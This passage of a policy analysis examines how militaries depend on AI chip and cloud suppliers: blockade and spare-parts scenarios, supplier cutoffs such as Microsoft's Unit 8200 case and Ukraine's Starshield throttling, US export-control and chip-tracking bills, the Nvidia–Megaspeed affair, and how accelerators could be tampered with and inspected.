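Installed accelerators would keep running trained models and would wear out fairly slowly. If 5% of the Pentagon's 100,000 accelerators failed each year and it had no replacements, about 86,000 would still work after three years. Keeping all 100,000 running for that long would take some 15,000 spares, which at $40,000 each would cost $600 million, less than 0.06% of the latest defence request. The failure rate is only an assumption, but even at twice that rate the spares would be cheap by military standards.

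Growth would suffer much more. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the most powerful AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019. In eighteen months without new chips, developers would lose a fourfold increase that they now plan on. They could still improve their software and train new models on old machines, but not on the scale they expected. Supporters of a fast commercial build-out can fairly point out that the accelerators already in American data centres would then be the country's main reserve. This is another reason to negotiate priority access early, because every owner would want to keep its accelerators once a blockade began.

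During a blockade, China would keep making accelerators, at least while it could get enough memory and spare parts for its factories. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies owned about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while the five American companies owned about 14 million. Huawei would need almost 25 years to close that gap at the rate it shipped chips in the last quarter of 2025, or about five years if it doubled its output every year. These estimates are rough because they leave out other Chinese designers and assume that no American chips fail. They suggest that a short blockade is unlikely to change which country has more computing power, but a long one might.

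Factories in the United States could replace much of the imported silicon, at least on a military scale. A wafer has room for about 60 chips of the largest size that a lithography machine can print, and a B200 uses two of them, so a wafer holds enough for about 30 accelerators. If two-thirds of those worked, each wafer would yield about 20, and 100,000 accelerators would take 5,000 wafers. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 with a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. On these assumptions, the Pentagon would need about a week of the factory's output, which a rated order could secure because the factory is on American soil. The wafers would still take months to process, and the factory was built for the B200's generation of chips, not the one Nvidia is introducing now.

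Packaging is the bigger obstacle. The first wafer of B200-generation chips made in Arizona, which Nvidia and TSMC celebrated in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC and the packaging company Amkor have planned packaging plants in Arizona, but these take years to build. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico by a different method, so Nvidia would have to adapt and retest its design to use it. During a blockade of Taiwan, the United States could therefore have working chips that it could not package into accelerators.

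The government set up the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program to address this problem. The Commerce Department has since paused or ended the programme's awards, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges Commerce Department to Detail Plans for Semiconductor R&D Programs*). The department also cancelled its award for a national chip research centre, and the auditors want it to explain what it will do instead. An administration that calls computing a foundation of national defence might be expected to protect this programme first, because packaging is the step where an American factory would most help the armed forces in a crisis.

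### What Congress has put in the 2027 defence bill

Congress could make some of this easier to plan for. Section 243 of the annual defence policy bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is headed "Department of Defense semiconductor requirements study". The bill's text, dated 8 December 2026, is evidently the version that the two chambers negotiated, since it provides for a joint explanatory statement.

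The procurement part of the bill also deals with *multiyear procurement*, which lets the Pentagon commit to several years of purchases at once. The items covered are destroyers, F-35 fighters, armoured vehicles and minerals processed in the United States. This part of the bill has no equivalent for accelerators or servers, although cloud companies have used the same kind of commitment to secure memory chips. That may be reasonable for now, because the Pentagon rents most of its AI computing and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would need in a war.

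A study could supply that estimate, but the officials who write it would need to start from the military tasks, work out how much computing each one takes, and then trace the chips through whichever company owns them. A survey of purchases would consist largely of older types of chip inside missiles, radios and aircraft, because those are most of what the armed forces buy. It would miss the accelerators that run GenAI.mil, which belong to cloud companies.

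## Can a supplier or its government cut a military off?

A memory shortage or a blockade hurts every buyer, but a company or a government can also refuse to serve one customer. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, trace this power to the way companies build international networks. Each new bank or manufacturer prefers to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so business concentrates in a few hubs, mostly without anyone planning it. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch every inmate. The government can also shut others out of the hub, or threaten to, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

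Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. A group of banks set it up in 1973 to replace the telex and avoid depending on one New York bank's rival system. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions used it, so a bank without SWIFT could hardly do business abroad. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, when the United States and the European Union both wanted them out.

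A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could get information from its internet companies but had no institutions for making them cut off another country.

The supply of AI hardware runs through a few companies. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are subject to American law, so the US government can act against their customers without another government's help. To act through TSMC or ASML, it needs cooperation from Taiwan or the Netherlands, or some control over the American technology in those companies' products.

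### How soon a refusal hurts

The harm from a cutoff depends on what the military already has. The table compares a rented service with an air-gapped system that the military owns and runs.

| What the supplier withholds | Rented cloud or model | Air-gapped system |
|---|---|---|
| The account or connection | Work stops at once, and the user can't reach stored data | No effect |
| The software licence | Work stops when the supplier revokes it | Work stops on the expiry date, if the software checks one |
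| Updates and security fixes | The supplier can leave this customer on an old version | Everything runs, but known flaws accumulate over months |
| Spare parts and repairs | The supplier handles these for as long as it serves the customer | Capacity shrinks over months or years, depending on the stock of spares |
| The next generation of chips or models | The customer falls behind over years | The customer falls behind over years |

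An air gap doesn't protect against a licence with a built-in expiry date, because the software can check a clock without a network connection. A ministry that pays for isolation should insist on a licence that doesn't expire. It also needs its own staff to run the machines, because a system run by employees of the supplier or its partner could run into problems within days of their leaving.

Missing a generation of chips does no harm at first, but at the recent pace the most powerful AI supercomputers will be sixteen times as powerful in three years. A military that couldn't buy new chips could still run the models it has. It could also run newer models whose weights are public, until those became too large for its machines to run.

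### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a company cutting off part of an armed force began on 6 August 2025, when the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Amnesty International describes a system that stored, replayed and analysed millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and noted that its standard terms prohibit such use.

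Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the company never looked at the ministry's data. Microsoft's reviewers used its own accounts, documents and emails, and found evidence that included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Encryption wouldn't have hidden this, because a cloud company must know how much storage to bill for.

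The unit may have lost little. It seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to Guardian extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian. Microsoft kept supplying the ministry with other products, and Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

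The unit had seven weeks between the article and the cut-off, plenty of time to copy files. Replacing software that analysts use every day takes much longer, as the Pentagon found with Claude. A provider that acted without warning during an operation would do far more damage. The case still shows that a company can cut off a military customer on its own judgement, under standard terms of service, without an order from any government.

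### Ukraine's satellite links

Ukraine depends on American companies for services rather than chips, and has suffered several interruptions. In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the US government openly suspended Ukrainian accounts, including the army's, on a system that distributes commercial satellite pictures. Maxar, the company that took many of the pictures, confirmed the suspension, which lasted about a week.

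The facts are much less clear for the interruptions of late 2026. Ukraine uses two SpaceX satellite networks, the commercial Starlink and its military version, Starshield, which it gets through an agreement with the US government. In October Ukraine reported that someone was throttling Starshield, causing drones to stop in midflight and fall, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. On 24 October it reported that the connection was back (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change*, 2026).

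The trouble returned in November. Ravid (2026) reports in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* that, according to a Ukrainian diplomat, Starshield shut down whenever a drone flew faster than 100 miles (161 kilometres) per hour. Another official said the restrictions affected 10% of missions on the first day, 50% on the second and 100% on the third. Interceptor drones have to fly fast to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones, some of which can reach 600 kilometres per hour, so a speed limit disables the drones that Ukraine needs for air defence.

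SpaceX said there had been "no change", and the Pentagon offered no explanation. Senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times they saw the limit as pressure during peace talks (Katola, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, 2026). The limit began shortly before President Trump's envoys met Vladimir Putin in Moscow. Trump said on 16 November that he hadn't heard of any restrictions, while US senators asked for records of how access was managed (EconoTimes, *Trump Says He Has Not Heard of Ukraine's Reported Starshield Limits*, 2026). By December, Musk was saying he had restricted only Starlink, while Kyiv was saying SpaceX had cited a technical issue (Vivdych, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, 2026).

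The timing fits political pressure but doesn't prove it, and a fault or a badly chosen setting could have had the same effect. The uncertainty was itself a problem for Ukraine's drone crews. Their country got the service under an American government agreement, and they couldn't tell whether to appeal to SpaceX, the Pentagon or the White House. A cloud company could similarly slow one customer's AI service by giving its requests a lower priority. The customer would notice the slow answers but might never learn the reason for them.

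### Which American laws reach abroad

Microsoft stored the Israeli recordings in the Netherlands but controlled them from the United States. Two American laws let the government obtain data held this way, and two others let it stop the service.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. The act followed a dispute in which Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails it stored in Ireland. Investigators normally need a judge's warrant to read the contents, and the provider can object in some cases if the order conflicts with foreign law. Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval.

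Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act matters more to a defence ministry. It lets American intelligence agencies compel US providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the general procedures but doesn't issue a warrant for each target. A foreign defence ministry is an obvious target, even an ally's.

A ministry can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys. Encryption offers less protection when the ministry runs a model, because the machine usually has to decrypt the data to process it. Encryption also does not stop a supplier from refusing service.

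The US president's broadest power to make American companies refuse a foreign customer comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring a national emergency, he can forbid them to deal with a named foreign person or organisation. In February 2025 Trump used the act to sanction the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that the prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that the prosecutor had been disconnected.

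American sanctions don't always apply to an American company's foreign subsidiaries, which is one reason to run a European cloud through a German subsidiary, as Amazon does. But the subsidiary still needs its parent's software and chips, which are subject to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department controls American goods, software and technology even after they leave the country, as well as some foreign products made with American technology. In 2020 it used its power over foreign products to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

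However, the Commerce Department has generally not treated the remote rental of AI chips as an export, because a company in Shanghai that rents accelerators in Malaysia doesn't import anything. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the annual defence bill released on 8 December 2026 would make the department require licences for remote access to AI chips. If the bill passes, Congress will have created part of a legal means of ordering cloud computing companies to shut a country out. Farrell and Newman found in 2019 that such a means was missing for the internet.

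### What denial did to China

China is the largest test of whether a government can keep AI hardware from a rival. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of Nvidia's best accelerators and of tools for making comparable chips. Nvidia designed weaker versions that met the rules, and did so again after officials tightened the rules a year later. By December 2026 Washington was letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China case by case, but not the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Beijing also had to agree. In January it let three of its largest technology companies buy the H200, according to sources in a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

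The controls are meant partly to hold back China's armed forces, but they apply to the whole country, and an army is hard to cut off because it needs far less compute than a company like Alibaba. In one case in March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At $40,000 each, that would be about 62,500 accelerators, well over half of the 100,000 in the Pentagon's hypothetical order. The real number would be lower if the sum included whole servers, and the charges are only accusations. But even a tenth of that estimate, about 6,250 accelerators, would be enough for a substantial military data centre.

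Renting computing power in foreign data centres also helps, even though a military would not want to send secrets there. A developer can train a model abroad on ordinary data and bring the weights home, where the military can adapt the model with secret data on its own machines.

China also built replacements. Duffy writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the developer Zhipu released GLM-5, an advanced model trained entirely on Huawei's chips, in early 2026. The United States had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist a year earlier. Duffy counts GLM-5 among five major Chinese models released within a month, all with many of the abilities of Claude or GPT at a fraction of the price.

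GLM-5 shows that a company can train a strong model without Nvidia chips. It doesn't show how much more time or electricity the training took, or that Huawei can make enough chips for everyone who wants them. At the end of 2025, China's companies had about a fourteenth of the computing power of the five largest American owners. The controls therefore seem to have limited how much AI China can run more than its ability to build a good model, and that ability may matter more to an army. It is harder to say how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused, because Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

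The new defence bill would go further. Its AI Overwatch Act would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. Its MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment and to stop maintaining machines already in Chinese factories, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). A maintenance ban would cut the factories off slowly, because they own the machines but need foreign engineers and parts to keep them accurate. Shepardson and Freifeld quote a former White House official who says that lawmakers softened the MATCH Act but that it would still ban American technology in several tools China can buy today. That would give Washington leverage over ASML, which uses American parts. Beijing denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip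 curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

### Could Nvidia switch off a chip it has sold?

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, the accelerator Nvidia then made for the Chinese market. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted chips to report their location, and that American experts had said tracking and remote shutdown were already possible. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied within a week that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them, because hackers would find and use them. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

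A customer can't fully verify Nvidia's denial, because no inspector could rule out a hidden function among billions of components. But a careful military can limit what such a function could do. An air gap blocks an outside order to shut a chip down. It makes things worse if the chip is built to stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue, because someone has to carry that permission in.

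Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, wants rules to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up (Reuters, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs, which a system would check before a chip could connect (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). If such a rule covered allied armies, Washington could stop machines they had bought outright by declining to renew a licence, and they might lose in a day computing capacity that they would otherwise lose over years.

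The Chip Security Act, the third chip measure in the defence bill, is much milder. It is meant to reveal smuggling, and one way to do that is to have a chip answer a signal, or "ping", from a trusted computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so a chip in Shenzhen can't answer a computer in Frankfurt quickly enough to appear to be there.

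A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act that would give the Commerce Department a year to require such a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". According to the text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the department could choose among several methods, including periodic on-site inspections. Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, sensibly argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the people being inspected can move incriminating items before the auditors arrive.

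The rule covers chips exported to any "foreign country", which on its face includes allies. An air-gapped machine can't respond to a ping, so the department would probably need on-site inspections to check it. A European defence ministry might therefore have to let inspectors into a secret building to count the accelerators. Such inspections would be intrusive, but they wouldn't enable anyone to turn the chips off.

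The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* says Google's parent company reportedly tracks its own accelerators in a similar way. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. Tracking would probably work for chips with a network connection.

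The security objection is stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers a new way into chips, including those of allies. A foreign intelligence service would want to know where a rival's military accelerators are. The risk depends largely on how the checks are done, since in-person inspections add no new software to attack.

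According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft act does not require kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. But it leaves open the option of slowing chips down later, after a feasibility study. Chinese officials can reasonably see this as a first step, whatever its sponsors intend.

Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That report describes a voice vote, but the bill history in WTFVote's *Chip Security Act* records 42 votes to none. By July, senators planned to add the act to their version of the defence bill (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA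 ride* (2026)). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). On 9 December the defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

### What a supplier loses by refusing

Defenders of American suppliers reply that a company which cuts off one customer will frighten the rest. Smith made part of this argument when he told Microsoft's staff that privacy has "business value" because customers need to trust the company. The argument has some force when applied to companies. Microsoft waited for a review, disabled only some services and explained itself in public, which is how a firm behaves when it wants to reassure its other customers. But concern for its reputation can also push a company towards a cut-off, since some of Microsoft's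 customers and many of its employees would have objected if it had kept storing the recordings.

A company's fear of losing business protects its customers much less when its government orders the cutoff. Nvidia had to comply with US export controls even though it didn't want to give up the Chinese market. The officials who order a cutoff don't lose the sales. A customer who leaves in protest may also remain within Washington's reach. Unit 8200, for example, reportedly planned to move from one American cloud to another. Farrell and Newman expect users to stay with an established hub because anyone who leaves alone bears most of the burden of leaving, so everyone waits for everyone else.

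A supplier that cuts customers off loses leverage later, as they build alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables and planned to use them against its enemies, and Germany responded by developing wireless. Farrell and Newman therefore warn of the "potential overuse" of such power. China has also responded to American controls by building alternatives, and it has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, metals used in magnets for missiles and aircraft. In October 2025 it announced rules that would generally have refused them to foreign armed forces, but it suspended the rules a month later as part of a trade truce.

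Nvidia's Huang told the Senate in December that China should be able to buy older generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll. Although such sales would benefit Nvidia, his reasoning is sound but incomplete. Washington can threaten to withhold chips only from a country that still wants them, and every refusal gives that country more reason to do without them. However, while China keeps buying the chips, they are useful to its army.

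The only real way for a company that sells AI to a government to enforce its terms is to walk away, as OpenAI acknowledged when it took over from Anthropic. Trump's June memorandum then banned companies from "pulling the plug" on military systems, in the words of The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. Duffy thinks that America's advantage abroad rests partly on trust that its companies are independent of the government, and that punishing one of them for its contract terms squanders that advantage.

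An allied ministry has good reason to share this concern. The June memorandum protects American forces from American companies, but no equivalent rule protects German or Ukrainian forces. If the ministry quarrels with Microsoft or Google, the company's wish to keep its other customers will probably delay a cutoff, as it did for Unit 8200. In a dispute with Washington, the company may have to cut the ministry off even if it takes the ministry's side.

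## Can the main chip supplier be trusted and overseen?

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because it could eventually replace Claude, although that took seven months. It has no comparable replacement for Nvidia, so a threat to stop buying from the company would be hard to believe. In November 2026 the US government had to decide how to treat Nvidia during a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former customer under investigation over exports of the company's chips.

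### Megaspeed's GPUs

The customer was Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 onwards, including more than 136,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. That is over a third more GPUs than the Pentagon's hypothetical order of 100,000.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring found signs that someone might be diverting chips. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents inspected Megaspeed's site with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to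 a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026).

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times account in which the handover was less orderly. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents to say that Jeff Kessler, a senior official in their department, had given the company permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him. According to a Commerce official, Kessler told the agents to follow procedure strictly, but some officials feared that the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

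The two departments mentioned neither the email nor a pause in their joint statement a week later. The order of events doesn't prove that one caused the other, and prosecutors have ordinary reasons to want control of a criminal case. Still, an investigator who gets an email like that from the country's most important chip company may feel pressure even if nobody intended any.

By December no authority had established that Megaspeed broke export rules, and the company calls its business "legitimate and lawful". Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of offences by Alice Huang, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

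On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms on its Entity List. American companies now need a licence to deal with these firms and probably won't get one (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). The department based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any had happened (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, but other companies faced no general ban on supplying it until the listing.

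### Eleven days without Huang

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips so that they fell within the limits. In October 2023 the government tightened the rules to cover those chips too. Nvidia had complied with the original rules, but regulators had to revise them to restrict the new products.

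Nvidia's board announced an investigation on Sunday 8 November, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026). Huang resigned on the Thursday, and Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. It made Colette Kress, its finance chief, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones as the board's first chair. On 17 November Jones told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

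President Trump had said the day before that he "would not mind" Huang's return. On 20 November he said that Huang should apologise and go back, and that he had discussed Huang with China's president, Xi Jinping. Two days later he publicly urged the board to act. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that officials, concerned about the economy, spent that weekend working on the return and gave the company assurances. Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that Trump also phoned into a board meeting. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* quotes the White House as saying that the president was "totally involved".

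Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang. The company announced that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that he posed no national security risk. Trump, citing his attorney general, said officials knew of nothing to suggest that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

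A board has good reason to ask the government about foreign spies, since the government has the secret information. The officials who answered, though, worked for a president who had publicly called for a particular outcome, and neither they nor the board had finished investigating. Their assurance may well be right, but a defence ministry can't treat it as an independent security assessment.

*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday and that the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 5%. One analyst said the board "knew it had no choice". Investors evidently thought Nvidia depended heavily on Huang, but it is less clear that its products do, since engineers plan accelerators years ahead. Jones had promised that deliveries and new designs would continue without interruption, but eleven days were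 too short to test that promise.

The greater danger for a military buyer may be financial. Nolan reports that some investors feared Nvidia's support for other AI companies could weaken or collapse without Huang. If the buyer's cloud provider is one of those companies, the buyer could lose service even if Nvidia's chips kept arriving on time.

### The hearing of 3 December

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang answered questions from House members in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and Teter followed the next day. A House committee wrote in its summary that the two appeared to contradict each other on several issues (Wang, 2026, *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*). The transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't judge how serious the contradictions are.

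On 3 December Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors, and perhaps to regulators, to justify sales to China. She cited his earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion.

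Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang replied, "It was not a lie," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But he conceded that he now thinks people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The two answers are compatible, because other buyers could be responsible for the smuggling. Under this administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Yang (2026) reported in November on another group of buyers, in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

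Senator Mike Rounds asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang said that during inspections of its data centres, Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at "some of the boxes". If so, Nvidia's own checks worked. But Commerce had asked for its sales records a month before the ban, so it is hard to know whether Nvidia would have acted without that request.

Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, possibly to customers with links to China's military. Huang answered that the renters are "not my customers". Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell servers to data centres and cloud companies, which sell computing time. Huang offered Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify a chip's identity and location, as a partial remedy, but acknowledged that some customers and countries may refuse it.

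Republican Katie Britt called Huang's support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable" and suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance. Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, wanted to subpoena the board about what it had known. Huang said he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the directors, who had not asked him directly until recently. He apologised for his personal conduct, denied ever giving Alice Huang confidential information, and said the government had never warned him about her.

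That day a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The statement counts in the company's favour because the department had been leading the Megaspeed case for over a year. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, has reportedly opened a civil investigation of Nvidia's disclosures. Senior Democrats on two other committees are examining the administration's own dealings with the company (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). The Banking Committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear on 17 December.

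Legal experts expect Huang to avoid an indictment but think he could lose his security clearance (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony raises questions about possible legal fallout*). If he lost it, the Pentagon would have to discuss secret requirements with other people at Nvidia, which would be awkward but wouldn't stop deliveries.

### Punishments the government can afford

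Nvidia earns money when its chips reach a foreign cloud company, and it bears the cost of any check that prevents such a sale. Even an honest company in that position has little commercial reason to investigate what happens to the chips afterwards. In November Nvidia gave a committee of independent directors oversight of export-control compliance and began looking for its first chief compliance officer. The effect of these changes will depend on whether the committee and the compliance officer can refuse a large order.

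Outside pressure on Nvidia depends on whether officials can credibly threaten it. They could label the company a supply chain risk, as they did Anthropic, but the Pentagon would then lose its main source of accelerators. The Commerce Department could in principle take away Nvidia's right to export. But Nvidia has to send its designs to Taiwan for manufacture, which American law treats as an export, so both the officials and Nvidia's managers know that such an order would probably stop the production of new chips for everyone.

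Fines are much easier to carry out. In July 2025 Cadence, one of a few companies that make the software for designing advanced chips, agreed to plead guilty to selling its tools to a Chinese military university. It accepted penalties of about $140 million, or some 3% of its 2024 revenue, and its American customers kept their software. For Nvidia, the same sum would be less than three hours' sales. But the civil penalty for an export violation can reach twice the value of the transaction. No court or regulator has found Nvidia's reported Megaspeed sales unlawful, but if one found that all of them were, the maximum penalty would be at least $9.2 billion. Shareholders would notice a fine of that size, which is about a week of Nvidia's sales, but it would not endanger the supply of chips.

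The government can also prosecute individual managers, refuse export licences for particular countries, or make a company accept an outside monitor as part of a settlement. So a state can discipline a supplier it can't replace, as long as the penalty falls on managers and shareholders and doesn't disrupt deliveries.

The harder problem is whether prosecutors would be willing to bring a case. Trump called Huang a "national treasure" and helped to restore him while investigations were still running. During the Senate hearing, he posted that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise". A prosecutor who found a violation could still hesitate, having seen how the stock market and the president reacted to one resignation. Congress can hold hearings and change the law, but it can't prosecute.

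### How someone could alter a chip

Overseeing Nvidia's sales does not establish that its chips are sound. Someone could tamper with an accelerator at several points. A disloyal engineer, or a company that licenses part of the design to Nvidia, could add a hidden circuit to the design. A foundry worker could change the finished layout before manufacture. Later, someone could replace a part in transit or alter the *firmware*, the built-in program that starts and controls the hardware.

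*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016) describes a working foundry attack built by Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They added a tiny capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, to the layout of a simple processor. Each time a nearby wire switched on or off, a little charge moved into the capacitor. In normal use the charge leaked away. But a program could switch the wire fast enough to fill the capacitor, which then flipped a bit and gave the program full control of the processor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find such a circuit, because they would have to trigger the same rapid switching by chance.

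Inspectors can instead take a chip apart and compare it with its design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One team made 40 small changes to the layout files of four real chips, so that the files no longer matched the chips. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and found 37 of the 40 differences. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small blocks of circuitry that make up a chip. All three misses were on the most modern of the four chips, built with a 28-nanometre process. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors and is built with a process several generations newer, so it would be much harder to check.

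The method also destroys the chip, so a military can inspect only a sample. Suppose an attacker altered 1% of the Pentagon's 100,000 accelerators, and inspectors always recognised an altered one. If they took apart 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the chips would cost $12 million. If the attacker had altered only ten chips, the chance would fall to about 3%. Comparing a chip with its design file also can't reveal a circuit that someone added to the file itself.

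It is uncertain how likely such tampering is. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips in servers made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. A state that wants to spy on a data centre can usually get in through a software flaw for less money and with less risk of exposure. An altered chip in an air-gapped system couldn't send secrets out, but it could still fail or return wrong answers at a critical moment. Running important tasks on two companies' chips and comparing the answers would catch some of those errors.

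### Why frontier chips bypass the trusted suppliers

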